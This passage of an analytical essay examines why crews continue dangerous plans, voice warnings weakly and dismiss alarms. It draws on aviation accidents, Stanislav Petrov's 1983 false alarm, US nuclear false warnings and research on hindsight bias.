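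The NTSB gave two causes in its press release, *Attempted Landing in Bad Weather, Failure to Deploy Spoilers Cited as Causes*: the crew did not break off the approach when severe storms reached the airport, and did not make sure the spoilers extended. American Airlines stressed the spoilers, which the NTSB had called the most important factor in the crew's inability to stop on the runway. The causes are connected, because continuing the approach created the workload that led the pilots to forget the spoilers. But if the spoilers had extended, the same decision to continue might have ended in another safe landing in a storm.

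By the end, the pilots had no good alternative, since breaking off the landing would also have taken them through the thunderstorm. Turning away earlier would have been much safer, but the evidence for doing so was weaker then.

### Why a plan is hard to stop

Conditions tend to worsen gradually, and no single wind report at Little Rock clearly called for a new plan. Orasanu and Martin argue that crews start in a "go" frame of mind and need substantial evidence to change their plan. Crews must justify the cost of a diversion, which is harder when the signs are ambiguous. Berman and Dismukes add that information arrives in pieces, which busy pilots forget before they can put them together.

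Workload also rises as the goal gets closer. On March 5, 2000, controllers brought Southwest Airlines flight 1455 in to Burbank, California, too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet above the runway, the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The pilots had to slow down, lose height and set the flaps at the same time, which left little attention for judging whether they could land safely. They touched down at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target, and the aircraft crashed through a fence and stopped near a service station. The captain told investigators he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast.

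Stopping brings a visible, certain loss, whereas the harm from continuing may never happen. Pilots can break off a landing and climb away to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around, but this takes time and fuel. Berman and Dismukes think that people generally prefer a tiny risk of disaster to a small, certain loss. People who buy insurance make the opposite choice, so the preference cannot be universal. Experience probably strengthens it in pilots, because each time they deviate from procedure and land safely, the next deviation seems less risky.

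Schedules and colleagues may add pressure, although pilots seldom blame their employer. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey of 2,340 pilots for the Flight Safety Foundation. Some rated, on a four-point scale, what had influenced their decision to land from an approach that broke the rules. In the main comparison group, company pressure averaged 1.25, peer pressure 1.81 and the pilots' own experience 2.68. These ratings may understate the pressure if, as Dismukes argues, pilots absorb an airline's goals for punctuality and fuel, which can unconsciously bias their sense of risk.

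Unlike these mechanisms, escalation of commitment depends on sunk costs. People put more into a failing course of action because of the money, effort or reputation they have already put into it and can't recover. A crew with plan continuation bias may have invested very little and may never consciously decide to go on, because the plan continues unless someone proposes an alternative. The two are hard to tell apart late in a job, and the pressure to finish the Macondo well could have contributed to either.

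### Into the storm near the airport

The accident at Little Rock might seem to show unusually reckless flying, but many other crews were also landing through storms. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, compared weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving in the Dallas–Fort Worth area on nine stormy days in 1997. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. "Heavy weather" here means level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rainfall intensity:

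| Aircraft that met heavy weather | Flew through it |
|---|---|
| More than 25 km from the airport | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| No aircraft on the same route in the previous ten minutes | 79 of 298 (27%) |
| Another aircraft on the same route in the previous ten minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
| Not running late | 79 of 531 (15%) |
| At least 15 minutes behind the normal flying time | 39 of 77 (51%) |

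Plan continuation bias would predict the effect of distance, but Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview the pilots, and they list several other possible reasons for it. Aircraft close to the airport have less room to turn aside, and their radar picks up more ground clutter. Their crews can also hear reports from the pilots ahead of them. Another aircraft's safe passage is evidence that the route is flyable, although wind shear can build up in the few minutes before the next aircraft arrives.

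Rhoda and Pawlak also tested whether aircraft that had to make several turns before landing, which adds to the pilots' workload, flew into storms more often than those coming straight in. They found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the workload explanation, because only 16 of the straight-in flights had met heavy weather near the airport, and nearly all the flights in both groups that met it flew through it.

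### Gates that fix the decision in advance

If pilots are bad at deciding to stop when they are busy and close to the runway, an airline can decide for them beforehand. It can do this by setting a stabilised-approach gate, a height by which the aircraft must be ready to land. The Flight Safety Foundation's guidelines set the gate at 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots are flying on instruments and 500 feet when they are flying by sight. By then the aircraft should be on the right path, close to its target speed and not descending too fast, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft fails any criterion at the gate or later. American Airlines had no explicit rule of this kind when flight 1420 crashed.

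Crews almost always continue when an approach is unstable at the gate, the height by which it should be stable. According to Blajev and Curtis, about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots break off only about 3% of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would try to land from about 388 of them. A couple of airlines reported near-full compliance with the rule to go around, which suggests that the low rate is not inevitable.

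One reason is that pilots find the criteria unrealistic. In the survey, they thought an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but thought they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. The Foundation's guidance may encourage this view, because it allows an aircraft circling to land to line up with the runway as late as 300 feet. Airlines also do little to enforce the rule. Fewer than half of the pilots who described landing from an unstable approach believed their company reprimanded pilots for it.

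Pilots who continued also saw less danger. The researchers studied pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years, and randomly assigned them to recall one event or the other. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the approach had seemed, those recalling a go-around averaged 4.20 and those recalling a landing averaged 2.36. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by cautious pilots going around and bold ones landing. But the approaches that pilots broke off had more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so to some extent pilots were going around when the danger was greater.

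Researchers disagree about how strict the gates should be. Berman and Dismukes want airlines to treat them as hard rules, because pilots may read a guideline as permission to bend it. Blajev and Curtis would allow some flexibility, which they expect would make pilots more willing to comply. For example, a crew that normally had to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway could allow itself ten seconds if the runway was long and dry. The pilots would have to agree on this before they began their descent, so they still couldn't change the limit during the landing.

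### When continuing usually works

Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so continuing may seem reasonable. Go-arounds also carry risks, and crews report a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, in about one in ten. Blajev and Curtis accept that pilots should go around only when landing would be riskier. They estimate that going around could prevent up to 54% of all airline accidents, but they do not subtract the accidents that the extra go-arounds would cause.

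A pilot's own record is a poor guide to which choice is riskier. Suppose one unstable landing in 100,000 ends in an accident. A pilot who makes one such landing a month for 30 years makes 360 of them, and has a 99.6% chance of never having an accident. If the risk were one in a million, that chance would be 99.96%. These chances are so close that an accident-free career gives the pilot almost no evidence about which risk is real. An airline industry with 400,000 such landings a year could tell the difference, because it would have about four accidents a year at the higher risk and one every two and a half years at the lower.

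The good record of unstable landings is also an average over very different approaches. It is some evidence of safety for a pilot who is slightly too fast above a long, dry runway. It was much weaker evidence for the pilots of flight 1420, who were landing in a thunderstorm with a crosswind above their airline's limit.

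## Why do people who suspect danger voice it weakly?

A colleague who sees the danger can sometimes stop a crew from continuing with a bad plan. But people who suspect danger often raise it as a question or a passing remark, partly because the person they need to persuade outranks them and partly because they are not sure they are right. Linguists call this indirect or softened phrasing mitigated speech. It avoids an open challenge but makes the concern easier to overlook or dismiss.

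### From command to hint

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, sorted pilots' requests into six kinds, from the most direct to the least. In their example, one pilot wants the other to steer around a storm that shows up as an echo, or "return", on the weather radar:

| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
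| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

A hint describes a problem and leaves the listener to work out what the speaker wants done about it.

Fischer and Orasanu gave short written descriptions of eight incidents to 69 captains and 88 first officers (the co-pilots who rank below captains) from three American airlines. In each incident, the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake. Participants wrote down exactly what they would say. Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that captains used commands about three times as often as first officers did, and first officers used hints about three times as often as captains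 did.

Both captains and first officers became more direct when the incident was more dangerous. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. The three most direct kinds of request rose from 24% to 47% of first officers' requests, but hints were still their most common choice. In the dangerous incidents, first officers also hinted more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing. These were only first attempts, made on paper, and Fischer notes that first officers might have become blunter if the captain had ignored them.

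In a further experiment, 63 pilots imagined that they had made the mistake themselves and rated how well each kind of request would work on them. Captains and first officers both preferred crew obligation statements to commands, even when the risk was high. They also rated requests with a reason more highly and found them no less direct. Captains rated hints from first officers fairly highly, perhaps because some, such as "Clearance was to 9000!", leave little to work out. But the instructions defined an effective request partly as one that kept a good atmosphere in the crew, so a high rating is weak evidence that a captain would act on the request.

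### Do softened warnings fail more often?

In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, a study for NASA, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) graded 1,725 utterances from the cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents as aggravated, direct, slightly mitigated or highly mitigated. For example, "Close the window" is direct and "Would you close the window?" is mitigated. Six airline crew members who graded a sample agreed with the researchers 80% of the time.

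Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to a superior. Others were less likely to take up a new subject if the speaker had softened it. Captains were also less likely to adopt a softened suggestion, though this result is based on only 62 suggestions. Charlotte Linde, one of the three researchers, reported the same pattern in a 1988 paper on accident transcripts.

These results do not prove that the softening made the suggestions fail. People probably soften the suggestions they are least sure of, and a captain may have good reason to turn those down. The statistical tests also treated every utterance as independent evidence, although only 25 people produced them all. The study had no uneventful flights for comparison. Goguen and colleagues wanted simulator experiments to test whether training people to speak more directly would improve a crew's performance.

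### Air Florida flight 90

One of the eight transcripts came from Air Florida flight 90, which took off from Washington National Airport in heavy snow on January 13, 1982. The plane barely climbed, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 78 people, including four in vehicles on the bridge.

The crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off, and ice had probably blocked the probes that supplied the thrust gauges. The gauges showed the normal take-off setting of 2.04, but the NTSB calculated in *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) that the aircraft was accelerating as it would at a setting of 1.70.

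While the aircraft waited to take off, the first officer pointed out a difference between the left and right engine readings, then suggested a harmless cause himself, hot exhaust from the aircraft in front. He also called de-icing "a losing battle" that gave "a false feeling of security", but did not propose going back for more de-icing.

The first officer was at the controls for the take-off, and about 12 seconds after the engines began speeding up he said, "that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said it was not right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning that they had reached 80 knots. The first officer said, "Naw, I don't think that's right", then "maybe it is", and finally, after the captain called out 120 knots, "I don't know." The NTSB concluded that the aircraft should have been able to stop without difficulty from any speed below 120 knots, so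 after his first remark he had a little over 20 seconds to get the take-off abandoned.

Some of these remarks were blunt, but none identified the problem or proposed stopping. According to *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, investigators thought the first officer could have meant the slow acceleration, the quiet engines or the position of the thrust levers. The captain may not have known which either. The NTSB called the first officer's comments "not assertive" and thought a firmer opinion might have prompted the captain to act. But it also listed the captain's failure to stop among the causes of the accident. He had heard several expressions of doubt and answered only one.

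### Avianca flight 52

On January 25, 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York, and 73 of the 158 people aboard died. Bad weather had delayed traffic, and controllers had kept the aircraft circling for a total of 77 minutes. The first officer made all the radio calls. At 8:44 p.m. he said, "I think we need priority", and then said they could wait only about five more minutes. He added that they could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport, because they would run out of fuel. According to the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the controller who arranged the next stage of the flight missed part of this because he had started a phone call on the crew's behalf.

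The controllers let the aircraft leave the holding pattern but otherwise treated it like any other flight. FAA's *Boeing 707-321B* explains that a crew declaring a fuel emergency tells controllers that its aircraft must land ahead of others. Asking for "priority" did not have that effect, though the crew seem to have thought it did, since one of them said during the approach that the controllers were giving them priority.

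The pilots could not see the runway on their first approach and abandoned it at about 9:23 p.m. The captain then told the first officer, "Tell them we are in emergency." The first officer confirmed the controller's heading and added that they would try again and were running out of fuel. The captain repeated the order and asked whether he had passed it on, and the first officer said he had. When another controller proposed taking them 15 miles out before turning back and asked whether they had enough fuel, the first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." The first engine failed about six minutes later. Even after two engines had failed, he asked for "priority" rather than declaring an emergency.

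On Fischer and Orasanu's scale, "We're running out of fuel" is a hint, because it describes a problem without asking for anything. The first officer also attached it to a routine reply, which made it sound less urgent. Mitigation is only part of the explanation. The captain had given a direct order, but the investigators thought his English was too limited for him to check what the first officer was telling the controllers. The NTSB also blamed poor traffic management and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Helmreich's *Anatomy of a system accident* likewise attributes the crash to hidden weaknesses in the wider system as well as to the crew's performance.

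### Does national culture explain it?

Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularised the idea that national culture plays a large part in such accidents. He argued that co-pilots find it harder to contradict a captain if they come from a country with high "power distance", where people readily accept hierarchy. His examples included Avianca 52 and Korean Air's accident record.

Fischer and Orasanu repeated their written experiment with 376 pilots from three European countries. Captains and first officers differed less in how directly they spoke than in the American sample, although earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had suggested that European crews were more hierarchical. European first officers gave more commands than American ones, and European captains hinted more. Pilots' survey answers about hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to how they would correct each other. However,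 the experiment included no Korean or Colombian pilots, so it does not rule out a larger effect in those countries.

Avianca 52 also fits the theory poorly. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency, so deference to the captain should have led him to do it, but he didn't. He may have been deferring to the controllers instead, as Gladwell suggested, or he may just as easily have believed that "priority" meant the same thing as "emergency". The first officer of Air Florida 90 also failed to get his point across, and his crew worked for an American airline.

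### Doubt as well as rank

People would probably soften some warnings even if everyone had the same rank, because early evidence of danger is often ambiguous. The first officer on Air Florida 90 had gauges showing the correct thrust, so he may have meant it when he said "I don't know."

A similar doubt may explain a question that a KLM flight engineer asked at Tenerife on March 27, 1977. His Boeing 747 had begun its take-off in fog, without clearance, while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. He had heard a radio message suggesting that the Pan Am aircraft was still there, and asked, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic yes and continued the take-off. The aircraft collided, killing 583 people. The engineer had raised the right point, but as a question, which a confident answer could settle. On the Deepwater Horizon, a trainee's question about the bladder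 effect was settled in much the same way.

Goguen and colleagues found that requests became more direct once the whole crew, including the captain, had recognised a problem, and especially once they had recognised an emergency. Crew members therefore spoke less directly while they still had someone to convince. This could be because they were less sure before everyone agreed, or because they were reluctant to correct a captain who hadn't yet seen the problem.

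A captain who hears "maybe" also cannot tell whether the speaker has weak evidence or is being polite about strong evidence. Fischer warns that listeners may mistake politeness for indecision. A speaker can avoid this by hedging only what is uncertain. Someone who says "We're accelerating too slowly, I don't know why, and we should stop" admits not knowing the cause but is clear about the evidence and the action.

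It is also hard to know when to speak. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers the same 37 accidents, from 1978 to 1990, that Orasanu and Martin later examined for plan continuation. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error. The NTSB counted 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers, and 53 of the 70 involved errors it had named as causes of the accident. The errors that most often went unchallenged were captains' failures to act when the situation called for a change, such as not breaking off a landing. There is no obvious moment to object to this kind of error, so a first officer may wait, hoping the captain is about to act.

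The NTSB could not tell whether crew members who said nothing about an error had noticed it, so these figures do not show how often people noticed an error and kept quiet.

### Training crews to speak up

The airlines' main remedy is crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge. It teaches junior crew to challenge captains and captains to invite those challenges. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a 1979 NASA workshop that used Tenerife as an example helped establish the idea. In June 1979 the NTSB recommended assertiveness training for junior crew, but Air Florida still gave this training little or no emphasis when flight 90 crashed in 1982. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), from the US Congress's audit office, reports that the regulator gave all airlines until March 1998 to adopt CRM.

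Many courses teach graded assertiveness, in which the speaker starts gently and becomes more direct each time the listener fails to respond. One version, PACE, has four steps: probe with a question, alert the other person to the danger, challenge the decision and, as a last resort, take emergency action. This spares junior crew members from having to decide under pressure how far they may go. But the steps take time. On Air Florida 90, the first officer had about 20 seconds to reach a clear call to stop, so he would have needed to start with something much more direct than a hint.

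The evidence that CRM changes behaviour is better than the evidence that it prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). They could not determine whether it had made flying safer, but they found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. These benefits may fade. The NTSB's 1994 review cites research by NASA and the regulator in which crews' attitudes improved after an initial course but tended to slip back without regular refreshers.

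Krifka, Martens and Schwarz are more positive, concluding that CRM has definitely made the major American and European airlines safer, "as far as this can be estimated at all". But flying was becoming safer anyway. According to the NTSB's review, American airlines had 0.42 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1970–78, 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. CRM spread during the later years, while aircraft and warning systems were also improving. And once every American airline had to provide the training, researchers had no untrained American airlines left for comparison.

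## When is it right to dismiss an alarm?

Crews who learn to speak up will raise more alarms, both real and false, and they cannot stop work for all of them. In the best-known case of a correct dismissal, an officer in a Soviet bunker in 1983 set aside a warning of nuclear attack that he could not disprove.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Oko, a group of Soviet satellites that monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. A siren sounded, and a screen showed the word "launch". The system soon reported four more launches and changed its message to "missile strike". It gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

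Petrov's job was to report any attack to the military and political leadership. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the rules required him to rely on the computer readouts, and that he knew any delay left the leadership less time. He instead phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

Petrov dismissed the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. The small number was fairly strong evidence of a false alarm. If one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, while nearly every false alarm would show only a few, the number alone would cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. But Chatham House,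 a London think tank, notes that the Soviet Union could not wholly rule out a limited first strike.

Petrov also distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and that Petrov spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. Even the alarm's high reliability rating made him suspicious, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that rating and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. This reasoning is risky because someone who distrusts a warning for being too strong may never accept any warning. At Three Mile Island, an engineer rejected genuine core temperatures partly because some of the readings looked impossible. Petrov had better grounds for doubt because he had worked on the system's software and knew its faults.

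His last reason, that ground radars had detected no missiles, was weak evidence of a false alarm. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only up to 15. Even in a real attack, then, the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to a note published with their article, while Russia Matters reports ten. Either way, the radars would probably have detected nothing by then whether or not missiles were coming, so the lack of detections had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

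The false alarm probably came from sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, were lined up when the siren sounded. The satellite viewed the field at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background sunlight. But high clouds lie above much of the atmosphere, and near the equinox they could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Different clouds would have lit up in turn, producing five apparent launches. If so, the five reports had a common cause and were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it fits with the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

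Most of what is known about Petrov's thinking that night comes from interviews he gave years later. Thirty years afterwards, he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. The alarm itself has better support, because Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded Soviet missile defence, disclosed it in the 1990s. Accounts also conflict about the satellite data. Chatham House writes that Petrov checked other satellites and found matching readings, which would have been evidence for an attack, whereas Forden and colleagues trace the alarm to one satellite.

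Specialists also doubt that he prevented a war. In Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces and co-wrote with Forden, says that the alert went up the chain of command automatically. He says the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and that the order itself would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC, however, wrote that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig's account is more convincing because it describes the actual procedure, and Chatham House also reports that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on a warning alone. Still, nobody knows how the leadership would have reacted if the duty officer had confirmed an attack.

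### American and Russian false warnings

In the United States, possible warnings of attack were so common that the military had a routine for them. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe conferences in which the main command posts compared their data. The more serious the threat looked, the more senior the people who joined. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held the following:

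| Conference | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Explain a harmless detection or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Consult senior officers and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 |

The sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Possible threats came up about once every four days, and none was an attack.

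At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched at the United States from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the displays did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The false numbers came from test messages that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analysed the warnings, constantly sent to check its lines. The messages were supposed to report zero missiles, but a faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

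The officers had better evidence than Petrov did. Strategic Air Command received data directly from the satellites as well as through NORAD, and the satellites should have detected the launches at once in a real attack. They detected none, which was strong evidence against an attack. The confusion that followed still worried Hart and Goldwater, who asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

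The false warning of November 9, 1979, was more realistic. Software for simulating a Soviet attack had somehow fed into the live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites reported no attack.

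One of these false warnings nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, describes it in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a phone call at 3 a.m. saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the 3 a.m. call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, but Gates attributes the warning to a misplaced exercise tape, which fits the November one.

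On January 25, 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia five weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Petrov's argument about numbers would have been little help, because Russian planners thought a real attack might begin with a single missile exploding high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), an officer at the warning station recalls that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and so required no extraordinary action. The operators could dismiss the alarm because they had measured where the rocket was going.

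Accounts also differ on how far up the chain of command this alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm very probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for him a day later. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10. The Nuclear Museum quotes R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused less than a full strategic alert.

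### Weighing the two mistakes

The same degree of doubt can justify acting in one case and waiting in another. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is the harm done by acting when nothing is wrong. Let M be the cost of a miss, which is the extra harm that comes from not acting when the danger is real. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when

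p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

M includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole disaster.

The threshold for launching nuclear missiles on a warning alone is very high. Russia Matters quotes an estimate that a nuclear war in 1983 could have killed about 100 million people on the first day. Launching on a false alarm would have started that war, so F is at least 100 million deaths. If the warning was real, launching would have saved some Soviet missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but not the people whom the incoming missiles were about to hit. Other Soviet missiles, including those on submarines, would have survived to retaliate anyway. Even if saving the missiles on the ground was worth as much as a million lives, the threshold would be 100 ÷ (100 + 1), or about 99%. Petrov's odds of 50-50 were far below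 that, so a launch would not have been justified.

This result depends heavily on M. Leaders who feared that a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate would consider waiting much more harmful. If M equalled F, the threshold would be 50%, the same as Petrov's estimate.

For a crew deciding whether to pause work on an oil well, the costs are reversed. Suppose pausing to repeat a pressure test costs $1 million, and a blowout the pause would have prevented costs $10 billion. The threshold for pausing is then 1 ÷ (1 + 10,000), or about 0.01%. A crew that is 95% sure of a harmless explanation should still stop, because the remaining 5% is about 500 times the threshold. Even if the pause cost $100 million, the threshold would be only about 1%.

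Each response to a warning has its own threshold, so a cautious organisation can take small steps early and keep drastic ones for stronger evidence. According to a 1980 Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive, bombers on the ground had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely it seemed. Their crews could start the engines and shut them down minutes later. But even this step was risky, because Soviet officers might have seen the alert and mistaken it for preparation for an attack. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

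Petrov was deciding what to report, which required a different level of certainty from deciding to launch. If he thought an attack and a false alarm were equally likely, the accurate report was that he could not tell. At those odds, calling the alarm false made sense only if he expected his superiors to overreact to an uncertain report, or thought a wrong dismissal would do little harm because other evidence would soon reach them.

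### The cry-wolf effect

People who face frequent false alarms tend to stop responding to the real ones too, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this effect on 138 students who had to respond to alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

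Matching the rate of response to the share of alarms that are real is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are real and an operator responds to a random 75% of them. The operator will be right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who responded to every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

The loss from matching is greater when misses are more harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, so an operator should respond to every alarm even when only 25% are real. Over 100 such alarms, responding to all of them means 75 false alarms, or 75 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. An operator who matches by responding to a random quarter of them will answer about 19 false alarms and miss about 19 real dangers, for a total of about 188 units. Matching can still make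 sense if the operator can tell which alarms are more likely to be real. Responding also takes attention from other work, and a busy operator should count that as part of the harm of a false alarm.

People are much less likely to ignore an alarm when they can check it against other data. In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, most people ignored a large share of the alarms when no more than half were real and they had no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could see whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took more effort, though a heavy workload from other tasks affected the result.

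This may help explain why the American officers handled their false warnings well. They had separate data to check and colleagues at other command posts to call. The Three Mile Island operators also had other readings, but little time to check them in the first hour, and Air France 447's pilots had even less time.

### Petrov and the accident crews

Petrov estimated that his chance of judging correctly whether his alarm was real was no better than even. His dismissal was easier to justify than the accident crews' mainly because it kept Soviet forces from moving towards an irreversible action, and the radars would soon have shown whether he was wrong. At Three Mile Island and on the Deepwater Horizon, dismissing the signs meant continuing on a dangerous course. The operators could have closed the block valve with little downside, and the drilling crew could have repeated the test instead of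 accepting the bladder effect as an explanation.

The risks were less one-sided for the pilots of Air France 447. Lowering the nose would have made matters worse if the aircraft had been flying too fast, as the pilot at the controls seems to have feared. He therefore had to work out which danger was real, because neither mistake was clearly less harmful.

All of Petrov's warnings came from one satellite system, and he had no independent sign of an attack. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had readings from several separate instruments that were all consistent with an open valve.

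People could have seen some of these differences at the time. Even without knowing whether the cement had failed, the drilling crew could have seen that a blowout would be far worse than running another test. Petrov knew that his five reports came from the same system, although he could not have known that sunlight on clouds might cause them all. His reasoning about whether the attack was real would have been harder to distinguish from the crews' reasoning. He had a fixed idea of what an attack should look like, he distrusted the instrument, and he was reassured when radars showed no missiles, though they could not yet have detected any. The operators at Three Mile Island also had a fixed idea of what a leak should look like. If Petrov's missiles had been real, investigators would probably have described his mistake similarly.

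## Were the signs clear at the time, or only in hindsight?

People think Petrov showed good judgement and the accident crews showed poor judgement partly because they know that no missiles came in his case and that people died in theirs. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts such assessments. The distortion is real, but it is not large enough to explain away every sign the crews misread.

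### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once people know it. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four sentences were false.

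Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Students who had read a false report that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those not told the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed likelier to students who had read the report. The report roughly doubled the odds they gave that outcome, and raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average.

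Believing in a particular outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after sharp reverses at 5.8. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who knows that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was open will probably overrate the importance of the hot drain pipe in the same way.

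Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helps. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. In another study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. Inquiries that rely on what witnesses recall thinking have the same problem.

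Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants. Even if the original result is taken at face value, the effect is moderate. Only about 2% of the students who read an outcome called it certain. An 11-point shift can make a fair chance look like a good one, but it would not make an obscure sign look obvious.

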